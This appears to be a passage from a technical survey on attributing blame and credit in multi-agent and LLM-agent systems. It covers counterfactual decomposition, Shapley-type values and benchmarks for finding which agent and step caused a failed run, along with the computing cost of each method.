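Even if we know how much an action mattered, we may want to know why. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the effect of one action into a part that later agents' reactions carry and a part that the changed environment carries. The method compares three outcomes:

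- Y(actual) is what happened.
- Y(reactions) is what would have happened if the original action had stood, but every agent had afterwards acted as it would have after the alternative action.
- Y(full) is what would have happened after the alternative action, with both the environment and the agents responding to it.

The total effect is then

Y(full) − Y(actual) = [ Y(reactions) − Y(actual) ] + [ Y(full) − Y(reactions) ]

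where the first bracket is the agents' part and the second is the environment's.

In a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, an AI recommends one of eight treatments at each step, and a clinician accepts it or chooses another. In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the patient's treatment later failed. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of succeeding, so the total effect of that change is 0.82. About 45.6% of this effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the remaining 54.4% comes from the change in the patient's condition.

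The Shapley value then divides the agents' part between the clinician and the AI. The value of a subset of agents is the effect if only those agents react to the alternative action while the others repeat what they actually did. This step is necessary because the agents' separate effects do not add up to their joint effect, whereas their Shapley values always do. Triantafyllou and colleagues examined 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, each with a total effect of at least 0.8, and found that the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95%.

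In the example, more of the agents' share of the effect goes to the AI than to the clinician. The researchers suggest that a clinician should foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the action. This implies that the other 26.5% of the effect came through the AI's reactions, and that about 19% came through the clinician's own later choices.

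These percentages describe the consequences of the clinician's choice at step 10. Measuring the AI's responsibility for recommending ventilation would require a separate calculation.

The split also depends on order, because the formula changes the agents' reactions first and the environment second. Changing the environment first, while holding the later actions fixed, could change the sizes of the two parts, as it did in one of the researchers' experiments. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does elsewhere, would avoid favoring either one.

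The method then divides the environment's part among time steps, according to how much knowing the noise at each step would reduce uncertainty about that part. In the sepsis example, almost all of it goes to the patient's state at step 13. An investigator can use this division to decide which moment to reconstruct carefully, but a large share does not show that anyone made a mistake at that moment. If nothing is random, the method cannot divide the environment's part.

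Another experiment used a language model as a planner that told two trained agents which objects to fetch and where to deliver them in a small grid. When the researchers forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the planner sent it to a different destination. The planner's share of the effect was still zero, and that agent received all of the effect attributed to the agents, because the planner never acts on the environment directly. If the agent repeats its original actions, the planner's new instructions change nothing, and if the agent reacts, its reaction already includes following them.

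An orchestrator that only sends messages would therefore always get zero credit, no matter how bad its instructions were. Deleting components had the opposite bias, since an orchestrator that only relayed messages could get half the credit. To judge an orchestrator this way, one should intervene directly on its instructions and measure the total effect.

### Responsibility for a strategy

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) combines counterfactuals with the Shapley value in systems whose probabilities are known. In its example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction, and each can brake or continue. Braking fails with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second, and the cars crash if neither stops.

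Suppose both continue. A coalition is a set of cars that keep their actual strategies, while the others do whatever makes a crash least likely. The value of a coalition is the resulting probability of a crash:

| Cars that keep their strategy | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The first car's degree of responsibility is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. The second car's is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.24. The first car's is higher because its brakes were more likely to work. The two add up to 0.88, since a 12% risk would have remained even if both had braked.

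This is in effect another intervention protocol, in which an absent agent behaves as well as it can. It suits questions about responsibility because it compares what agents did with what they were able to do. But the degrees apply to strategies and do not depend on how a particular run turned out, so if both cars brake and still crash, each has degree 0.

Mu and Najib also extend a formal logic so that designers can write requirements such as "this car's responsibility for a crash within two steps is at most 0.3" and have software check them against a model of the system. The memory this check needs grows polynomially with the size of the model, but the time may grow exponentially. They show how to compute stable strategies for agents that weigh their rewards against their responsibility. These methods require a complete list of states, actions and probabilities, which is realistic for a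 road junction but not for an agent that writes free text.

### Language models as agents

Most of these methods are hard to apply to language models. Repeating a model's random draws requires its token probabilities and control of its sampler, and companies that sell access to a model often provide neither. Even with both, common sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens remove the guarantee of counterfactual stability, as Chatzi and colleagues point out.

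If nobody stored the noise, an investigator can try to infer it from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) samples noise values that would have produced the observed tokens. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to generate alternative versions of student writing after a change to the model's input. Because many noise values could have produced the same text, inferring the noise gives a range of possible counterfactuals. It also still assumes the Gumbel mechanism.

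A deeper problem is that the same token can mean different things in different situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Reusing the noise to infer what the agent would have done if it had met a lion makes option 2 more likely again, but in the lion scene option 2 is to face the animal.

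One proposed method works with the meaning of an action instead of its tokens. An analyst, or another language model, first labels each action as, for example, cautious or courageous. The method then infers how cautious the agent would have been in the new situation and samples an action to match. It needs only the model's outputs. In tests on text games, short biographies and Reddit comments, its counterfactuals were more consistent in meaning than token-level ones. But the result depends on which labels the investigator chooses. If the labels describe courage, the counterfactual preserves courage and may change everything else.

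Exact replay can fail even without deliberate randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that hosted models may give different answers to the same input at temperature 0, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is processing. The method therefore keeps the run up to a chosen step, lets the model decide again from there many times, and measures how often the outcome is bad. This estimates how likely failure was from that step on, rather than reconstructing what would have happened in this case.

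Repeating an early step also repeats everything after it. A harmless first step can therefore seem important just because the decision that caused the failure comes later and might turn out differently the second time. To avoid this, Shah blames the last step at which repeating the decision still makes a statistically significant difference to the outcome.

That rule picks out a single step, so it cannot describe a failure that requires two mistakes. In a simulation by Shah, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong in 30% of repeats. Keeping both mistakes guarantees a bad outcome, while repeating both steps lowers its probability to 0.09, a reduction of 0.91. Repeating only one step lowers the probability by 0.7, so the two separate effects add up to 1.4, more than the total reduction. The exact Shapley value is 0.455 for each step, and the method estimated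 0.44 and 0.45. Such tests show that the arithmetic works when the causal structure is known. Shah's demonstrations with an agent used simulated tools because repeating a real refund or deletion would have real consequences.

The number of possible alternatives is also a problem. A voter has two options, but an agent can write almost anything, including the correct final answer. If every possible text counts as an alternative, nearly every step of a failed run is a but-for cause, because some other message at that step would have made the run succeed.

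Researchers therefore restrict the alternatives. C3, a method described in the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), uses only other messages or actions sampled for the agent in the same context as alternatives. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for three small corrections to each step of a failed run, and hold the step responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. In most of the runs they repaired, only one or two steps met this condition, so the restriction keeps responsibility from spreading to every step.

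But the result depends on the model that proposes the corrections. A step may be judged not responsible because none of the three proposed corrections worked, when a stronger model might have found one that did. In three of their four benchmarks, Bonagiri and colleagues also had to predict whether a correction would have succeeded, because they could not re-execute the rest of the run.

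## Finding the agent and step behind a failed run

Engineers who cannot repeat a failed run usually diagnose it by reading the transcript to find where the work went wrong. This can take a long time. For example, if a browsing agent reported that it could not find a figure, the engineer may have to visit the same web pages to learn whether the figure was missing or the agent overlooked it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this reading. The model gets the log of a failed run and has to name one agent and one step. An imagined repair defines the correct answer. Write Z(τ) = 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and write τ(i, t) for the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if

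Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0

and the decisive error step is the earliest t for which this holds. The steps before t stay as they were, while the later ones change in whatever way makes them correct.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs, mostly on questions that require web research. In 126 of these runs, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the question, and the logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

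Three experts labeled the agent, the step and the reason for each failure. They spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per run, and marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, and checked samples of each other's work.

The researchers tried three ways of prompting a model to find the error:

- Whole log: the model reads everything at once and names the agent and the step.
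- Step by step: the model sees one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Halving: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half, until one step is left.

These are the original results for GPT-4o, as percentages of correct answers, when the model did not know the right answer to the team's question:

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
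|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

For the generated teams, every method found the step behind the failure less often than random guessing would have. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, probably because naming the agent requires comparing several agents' behavior, but the model often missed the exact step. In Magentic-One's longest logs, all three methods almost never found the step.

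The diagnoses were more useful in aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One runs, each method attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as did the experts. An engineer could therefore have used GPT-4o to choose which agent to improve, even though its diagnosis of any single run was unreliable.

### Scores since then

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several of them directly on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% of the steps for generated teams, and Claude Opus 5 found 50.8%. Both found 35.7% for Magentic-One.

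*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentLocate, in which a judge model proposes an agent and a step as the source of the failure. Three evaluators with different prompts review the proposal and vote on it, with each vote weighted by the evaluator's stated confidence. The judge then trains on the evaluators' comments and verdicts.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines how information passes between steps. It estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then checks up to two of those sources for signs that the agent misread them or ignored the task's requirements. This can distinguish an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached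 the final answer. A final prompt gives the model the whole log and the findings from these checks, and the model can still attribute the failure to any step.

BLADE gets all its judgments from Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options. Across 1,228 failed runs in five sets, BLADE found 57.6% of the steps and 66.8% of the agents behind the failures, counting each set equally. The table shows results on the original Who&When runs. The numbers of runs for Opus 5 and AgentLocate are inferred from their percentages.

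| Method | Runs tested (generated, Magentic-One) | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 126, 58 | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Whole log, Jev | 126, 58 | 64.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 24.1 |
| BLADE, Jev | 126, 58 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 31.0 |
| Direct prompt, Opus 5 | 63, 28 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
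| AgentLocate, Qwen 2.5 7B | 42, 24 | 69.1 | 38.1 | 62.5 | 16.7 |

Only the first three rows use the same runs under the same conditions. They suggest that most of the progress came from switching models, since Jev with the whole log already found 50.0% of the generated teams' steps and BLADE's checks added four points. Part of the gain from GPT-4o to Jev may also come from formatting. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and including a short version of the experts' instructions, in a setting where the model was given the correct answers.

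Xia and colleagues split Who&When into training and test runs, so AgentLocate's scores cover only the test runs and come from a judge trained on similar ones. The best comparison is with the same small model without AgentLocate, which scored 31.0% for agents and 19.1% for steps on the generated teams. With so few runs, small differences mean little. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 found 39.3% of the Magentic-One steps in Zheng and colleagues' test, a lead of only one run over Opus 5.

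BLADE's average of 57.6% also combines very different tasks. Three of its five sets come from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which researchers insert an error into a run. For Magentic-One, BLADE found 80.9% of the inserted errors but only 31.0% of the natural ones. Part of the gap is due to run length. Among runs with inserted errors, BLADE's accuracy was 78.8% for those with four to seven agent steps and 56.1% for longer ones. An inserted error also has a known location, so its label is not in dispute. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, a field in the log revealed that location. Guo and colleagues removed the field before testing, and scores from any method that saw it would be invalid.

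Training can raise the scores further, but trained models are usually tested on other data. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a model that identified 81.0% of agents and 63.3% of steps on the TracerTraj benchmark. Whole-log prompting found 20.5% of steps on the same benchmark. None of these figures can be compared with scores on Who&When.

Zheng and colleagues argue that models contain more information about the failing step than appears in their answers. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognize the step the experts had labeled. On the generated teams, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B found 47.6% of the steps, while the model's own answers found at most 14.3%. However, the probes were trained on the experts' labels and the prompted model was not, so some of the difference may come from the probes learning the experts' labeling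 habits. A second technique strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write its answer, which raised the accuracy of the answers to 30.2%.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and benchmarks define the label differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, present TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs. For them, the decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

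t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

If a later component is supposed to catch an error, the run can still recover until that component misses it. The label therefore goes to the component that missed the error, whereas under Who&When's definition it goes to the one that made it.

Suppose a user asks how many people a company employs:

| Step | Component | What happens |
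|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Assigns a search, a written answer and a check of the answer against its source |
| 2 | Search agent | Opens the company's annual report, which gives 2,400 employees, and reports 4,200 |
| 3 | Writer | Writes an answer that gives 4,200 |
| 4 | Checker | Opens the annual report, overlooks the difference and approves the answer |
| 5 | Planner | Sends the answer to the user |

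Who&When's definition assigns the failure to the search agent at step 2, because correcting its report would have led to a correct answer. TraceElephant's definition assigns it to the checker at step 4. Both mistakes are but-for causes, since the answer would have been right if either agent had avoided its mistake. If we compare each agent with a replacement that does its job perfectly, the Shapley value splits the blame equally between the two. Both benchmarks assign all the blame to one agent, and they differ only in how they choose which one.

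The same diagnosis can therefore be wrong on one benchmark and right on the other. Xia and colleagues found that the methods they tested on Who&When often wrongly blamed verification agents. They suggest this happens because these agents work late in the run, where earlier mistakes first become visible. Some of those diagnoses may have been correct under TraceElephant's definition.

TraceElephant's formula also depends on what counts as a feasible continuation. If any agent might notice any error, almost no failure is inevitable before the last message, and the component that sends the answer would nearly always be blamed. The experts who labeled the runs evidently did not read the formula that way, because most of their labels for two of the three systems fall on early steps. They asked whose job it was to catch the error, so the wording of a prompt can change which component is blamed.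 If the checker had been told to review only the answer's style, the label would go back to the search agent, even if every message in the run were the same.

When the experts first labeled independently, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even people who share a definition often place the error at different steps.

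### What fuller records add

Who&When's logs contain each agent's output but not its input. In the example, such a log would show that the checker gave its approval, but not whether it had received the annual report. If the report was missing, the checker could not have caught the error, and the fault may lie with the component that should have supplied it. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone.

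TraceElephant therefore records every agent's full input, together with the tool calls, the prompts and the system's code. The researchers gave GPT-4o tools for looking through these records, then removed parts of them:

| Records available | Agent (%) | Step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 | 30 |
| Without the system's configuration and design | 57 | 23 |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56 | 19 |
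| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |

The inputs helped most in finding the step, and the ability to rerun parts of the system helped less. For the reruns, the researchers had the model suggest up to three possible errors, changed the input at each suspected step and watched the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the correct step was found in about six more of the 220 runs. Agent accuracy hardly changed.

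Even a complete record of a run leaves out decisions that people made before it began, such as the creation of PocketOS's token. If a benchmark required the cause of that failure to be a step in the run, the failure would have to be attributed to something the agent did that day.

### Testing a diagnosis by running the system again

A diagnosis from a transcript is a guess about what would have happened after a correction. DoVer, the method that Ma and colleagues developed, tests the guess by making the correction. It works as follows:

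1. Divide the log into trials, each of which starts when the system makes a new plan.
2. Have a model suggest an error in each trial.
3. Turn the suggestion into an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction it gave another agent.
4. Restore the system to its state just before that step, insert the edit and let the run continue, three times.

The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents followed the edit in at least two reruns, the diagnosis is partially validated if those reruns got at least one milestone further, and refuted if they didn't. All other cases are inconclusive.

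Ma and colleagues reran Magentic-One on the Who&When questions because the system's state cannot be restored from the published logs. They also added easier questions from GAIA. They used GPT-4o to run the agents and to diagnose the failures.

| Questions | Successful reruns | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
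| GAIA, all levels | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

In a different system that solves school mathematics problems, 49.0% of the reruns succeeded. For comparison, Ma and colleagues tried two simpler methods on the 26 failed runs in the second row, and neither repaired any of them. One method had the model criticize and revise the final answer, and the other gave the agents feedback and an extra round of work.

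Refuting a diagnosis can be very informative. In one run, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, and the agent did, but the run failed again. The agent had already opened that file in the original run.

Most of the inconclusive results arose because DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, and editing those cannot give another agent an ability it lacks. In another run, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer repaired three runs that had been inconclusive.

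A successful rerun shows that a change at that step can save the run, but not that the original step was a mistake. A new plan might avoid an error that another agent would otherwise make. The run might also have succeeded on a second attempt without any edit. This seems especially likely for the mathematics problems, because the system had solved 91% of them the first time, so some of its failures may have been chance errors. Rerunning from the same step without an edit, as Shah's method does, would show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

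### Why successes and failures may need different methods

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose training agent teams with both the Shapley value and the seemingly cruder method of naming one step. Their proposal is theoretical, and they have not yet tested it.

When a run succeeds, its score is between 0 and 1, and the Shapley value divides that score among the agents. Each agent's share φ is then divided among its k messages. A judge labels every message s = +1 if it advanced the agent's contribution, −1 if it worked against it and 0 if it did neither. The message's share is

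φ × [ 1/k + λ (s − average s) ]

where λ is a constant of at most 1/2. Suppose an agent has a share of 0.6 and wrote three messages with labels of +1, 0 and −1. With λ = 1/4, the messages get 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.6.

When a run fails, its score is 0, so the agents' shares must add up to 0. Yang and colleagues argue that this blurs responsibility and may penalize agents that tried to repair the damage. In the search agent example, if no smaller team could have answered the question either, every coalition is worth 0 and every agent gets 0, including the planner, which did nothing wrong.

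Shares that total zero can still be informative. If agent A can solve a task alone and agent B spoils the result, A alone is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. A's Shapley value is then +1/2 and B's is −1/2, which correctly identifies B as the cause of the failure. An analyst can also avoid the zero total by dividing the failure instead of the score, which gives the equal split between the search agent and the checker. The total depends on the chosen outcome and intervention protocol, so a total of zero does not rule out using the Shapley value for failures in general.

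For training, though, a specific message may be more useful than a share. Yang and colleagues use a judge to look for the first harmful message. The judge reads the beginning of a log and decides whether the run is still on track. They pair that message with a better alternative and train the agent to prefer the alternative. Another judge reads the later messages and credits attempts to bring the run back on course.

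To save computation, Yang and colleagues find the harmful message by binary search, which works only if a run that has gone off track stays off track. Suppose message 2 of an eight-message run contains an error, message 4 corrects it and message 6 contains a new one. The judge finds the run on track after message 4, so the search continues in the second half and identifies message 6. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, the answer should be message 2, although message 6 made the run fail.

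### Failures with several causes

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and considered 14 of them uncertain. On those 14 runs, GPT-5 agreed with the label only 7% of the time, compared with 53% on the other 15. In nine of the uncertain runs, the system had made several attempts with different strategies, and each attempt had its own error. In five, more than one agent was at fault. For example, an orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labeled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

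Labels become even less stable when a failure needs more than one correction. Suppose that in the example the writer also gives the wrong year, and the checker overlooks this too. Under Who&When's definition, the search agent is still responsible, because the definition assumes that correcting its mistake makes all later steps correct. Under Xia and colleagues' definition of the decisive step, the same agents run the later steps again after the correction. If the writer and the checker repeat their mistakes, correcting the search agent no longer saves the answer. The checker's step is then the earliest one whose correction does, so the blame moves to the checker. Without a checker, no single correction would be enough, and the run would have no decisive step.

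Jiang and colleagues define the correct answer as a list of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of error, but their tests of step accuracy use only one faulty agent and one faulty step per run. The Aegis-Bench benchmark has almost 25,000 inserted errors in 9,533 runs, but it labels only the faulty agents and the types of error.

A list of faults also leaves out how they combine. When the example includes both mistakes, the list contains the search agent, the writer and the checker. An engineer would learn more from the smallest sets of corrections that would have made the run succeed. One set corrects only the checker, and the other corrects both the search agent and the writer. DoVer could search for such sets by testing combinations of edits, but the number of reruns would grow quickly with the number of suspected steps.

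## Cost, and whether the choice of rule changes the answer

The computation needed to test combinations of edits grows quickly, and the same is true of combinations of components. A system with n components has 2^n coalitions, so each added component doubles the number. Every coalition except the empty one needs many runs, because language models' outputs are random. Lu and colleagues ran every coalition three times on each of 100 tasks, and they kept their teams to four or five workers so that they could test all the coalitions.

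This is what the same procedure would cost at an assumed ten cents per run:

| | Five components | Fifteen components |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions, without the empty one | 31 | 32,767 |
| Runs for exact Shapley values | 9,300 | 9,830,100 |
| Cost of exact Shapley values | $930 | $983,010 |
| Runs for leave-one-out | 1,800 | 4,800 |
| Cost of leave-one-out | $180 | $480 |

Real runs can cost more than that. On BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark of research questions, Lu and colleagues spent $4,165 per repetition on deleting agents in every combination for the four team forms together, and $1,857 on leave-one-out.

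### Sampling orders

Unlike grouping, sampling saves runs without changing the rule. Since the Shapley value is an average over orders of joining, we can estimate it from a random sample of orders. Fifteen components have about 1.3 trillion orders, but a few thousand may be enough. The estimate from m random orders is

estimate of φ(i) = (1/m) Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where P is the set of components that joined before i in each order. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of i's contributions. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders.

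Each order can be run on one new random task instead of all 100, because by additivity the average is the same. An order of fifteen components then takes 15 runs, one after each component joins. If σ is 0.5, 1,000 orders cost $1,500 and give a standard error of about 0.016. This is precise enough to detect a component with a share of 0.2, but not to rank components with shares of about 0.012, the median that Lu and colleagues found for model replacement. Reducing the standard error to 0.004 would take 15,625 orders and about $23,000. This is still far cheaper than the exact calculation, whose cost doubles with each added component, while the cost of an order grows in proportion to the number of components.

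*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test of sampling on an artificial game in which pairs of agents interact. With 200 sampled orders, the average error in an agent's share was 0.012. The average error for leave-one-out was 0.170, and extra runs would not reduce it, because leave-one-out credits each interaction in full to both agents.

### How far the rules agree

Lu and colleagues compared four rules on four benchmarks and four team forms. The average rank correlations among the Shapley, Owen and Myerson values were between 0.76 and 1.0. Some of this agreement is automatic because they put all the workers in one group and the orchestrator in another, which makes the Owen value equal the Shapley value in teams without an orchestrator. The Myerson value can differ from the Shapley value only in centralized teams. The rules sometimes differed a lot where they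 could differ. In centralized PlanCraft teams under model replacement, the correlation between the Myerson and Shapley values was 0.37.

Leave-one-out's average correlation with the Shapley value was 0.82 under deletion, 0.77 under prompt optimization, 0.70 under imagined removal and 0.66 under model replacement. It used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than computing the Shapley value. The savings were smallest under deletion, where small teams use few tokens anyway and teams without their orchestrator cannot run at all. The largest saving, 11.9 times, was for model replacement on WorkBench, the benchmark of office tasks. The saving in dollars was only 5.3 times, presumably because the substitute model uses more tokens but costs less per token.

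Under deletion, the Shapley value and leave-one-out agree best when a team has an indispensable agent. On LiveCodeBench, where only the Coder can write a solution, their correlation was 0.95 to 1.00. Both rules rank the indispensable agent first, and it also brings their scores for the other agents closer together. Leave-one-out measures an agent's contribution when everyone else is present, a case that gets 1/5 of the Shapley weight in a team of five. The other agents can contribute only after the indispensable one has joined, which happens in half of the orders, so this case makes up 40% of the weight that can affect their scores (1/5 out of 1/2). If the indispensable agent were always present, that share would fall to 25%. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values that way, the correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

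Redundancy, as with the two WorkBench agents that share a role, has the opposite effect. Under deletion, the correlation was 0.50 in independent teams and 0.10 in decentralized ones. It was 0.90 in centralized teams, where the orchestrator is indispensable and can divide the work between the pair. The correlations for independent and decentralized teams were low not only with GPT-5.4 but also with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in every role, at 0.36 and 0.10.

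In a team of five, swapping the first and fourth agents in otherwise identical rankings is enough to produce a correlation of 0.10, so a value that low doesn't mean the rankings disagree completely. Most of the leave-one-out scores on WorkBench were also close to zero, so their order may be largely noise.

To test whether the choice of rule matters in practice, Lu and colleagues changed the agents one at a time in the order each rule recommended, then averaged the success rate over all the steps. Leave-one-out did only 0.004 worse than the Shapley value, compared with a typical average of 0.38. The Owen and Myerson values differed from the Shapley value by about 0.001. The kind of change mattered much more, with averages of 0.29 for deletion, 0.42 for model replacement and 0.49 for prompt optimization.

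This test makes the rules look more alike than they are. The test of every ranking starts with the unchanged team and ends with all the agents changed, so for a team of five, only four of the six measurements can differ between rules. But an engineer who plans to change one agent needs to know only which agent ranks first, and the evidence that leave-one-out can identify that agent is good. In a second set of experiments with other models, leave-one-out and the Shapley value ranked the same agent first in 39 of 47 settings. On WorkBench, deleting the most dispensable agent according to leave-one-out raised success by 3.5 percentage points and reduced token use by 26.5%.

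Dividing money or blame, however, depends on the size of each share, which rank correlations ignore. In the system with a planner and two interchangeable search tools, the planner always ranks first and the tools tie, but the planner gets 1 under leave-one-out, 2/3 under the Shapley value, and 1/2 under the Owen value with the tools in one group.

The same thing happened in hybrid teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Under deletion, the Owen and Shapley rankings had a correlation of 0.97, but the normalized entropy (1 means equal shares) was 0.86 for the Owen value and 0.58 for the Shapley value. Neither the orchestrator nor the workers can produce anything alone, so the Owen value must give the orchestrator half of the credit. Splitting the other half equally among the four workers gives an entropy of 0.86. An entropy of 0.58 would fit an orchestrator with about three quarters of the credit and four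 equal workers. If the orchestrator and the workers came from different vendors, the choice of rule could move about a quarter of the payment between them.

### Banzhaf or Shapley weights

The Banzhaf value also averages marginal contributions, but it counts every coalition equally:

β(i) = Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] / 2^(n−1)

The Banzhaf and Shapley values both average a component's marginal contribution over every coalition of the other components. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, while the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. In a system of fifteen components, the coalition of all fourteen others has a weight of 1/15 under the Shapley value and 1/16,384 under the Banzhaf value. Most coalitions contain about half of the components, so they dominate the Banzhaf value.

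Naudot and colleagues explain such weights as assumptions about which coalitions are likely or relevant. One such assumption is that each of the other components is present with probability p, independently of the rest. The planner then makes the difference if at least one tool is present, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A tool makes the difference if the planner is present and the other tool is not, which happens with probability p(1 − p).

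| Probability that each other component is present | Planner | Each tool | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (leave-one-out) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | 0.0475 | 1.0925 |
| 1/2 (Banzhaf value) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Average over all values from 0 to 1 (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |

The Banzhaf value suits questions about influence when we do not know which other components will be present. For example, the maker of a search tool might want to know how often the tool would matter in systems that customers assemble unpredictably. The Banzhaf value is unsuitable for dividing a bill or a penalty, because its shares need not add up to the total. Shapley shares always do, so the Shapley value is better for that purpose. For a deployed system whose parts rarely fail, neither value rests on a realistic assumption about which components are present. If each component works 95% of the time, the second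 row describes the system better than either value does, and it is close to leave-one-out.

Naudot and colleagues recommend leave-one-out for direct decisions about a single component, because it is the only one of these rules whose sign always shows whether removing that component from the full system would help or hurt. Suppose any one or two of three agents can solve a task, but all three together interfere with each other and fail. Each agent's Shapley and Banzhaf values are 0, because the help it gives when it joins first cancels the harm it does when it joins last. Its leave-one-out score is −1, correctly showing that removing any one agent would fix the system.

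### Populations of a million agents

Averaging over p also points to a method for populations that are far too large for coalitions. Aumann–Shapley attribution treats every agent as something that can be partly present. It raises all the agents from a baseline to their actual state at the same time and records how much of the change comes from each. If a number x(i) describes agent i, b(i) is its baseline and f is the outcome, then

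φ(i) = [ x(i) − b(i) ] × ∫ ∂f/∂x(i) dt

where the integral runs from t = 0 to t = 1 and evaluates the derivative at the point b + t(x − b). If several numbers describe an agent, its share is the sum over all of them.

In Mei and Lin's revenue example, price rises from $1 to $2 while sales rise from 10 to 16, so revenue rises by $22. A small change in price changes revenue in proportion to sales, which average 13 along the way, so Aumann–Shapley attribution gives price $1 × 13 = $13. A small change in sales changes revenue in proportion to price, which averages $1.50, so sales get 6 × $1.50 = $9. The Shapley values are the same here because revenue is just price times sales, but the two rules can differ for other formulas. If the outcome is x²y and both numbers rise from 0 to 1, the Shapley value gives each 1/2, while Aumann–Shapley gives x 2/3 and y 1/3.

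The method doesn't require running any coalitions, but it does require a formula for f that can be differentiated twice and has continuous second derivatives. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* applies it to two weeks of public data from Bluesky, a social network, with 1,671,587 active users. Three numbers described each user, all on a logarithmic scale: followers, posts on a topic and replies received. One measure of a topic's popularity was log(1 + the product of the three averages). For a million users, the calculation took about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for Shapley values estimated from 1,000 samples.

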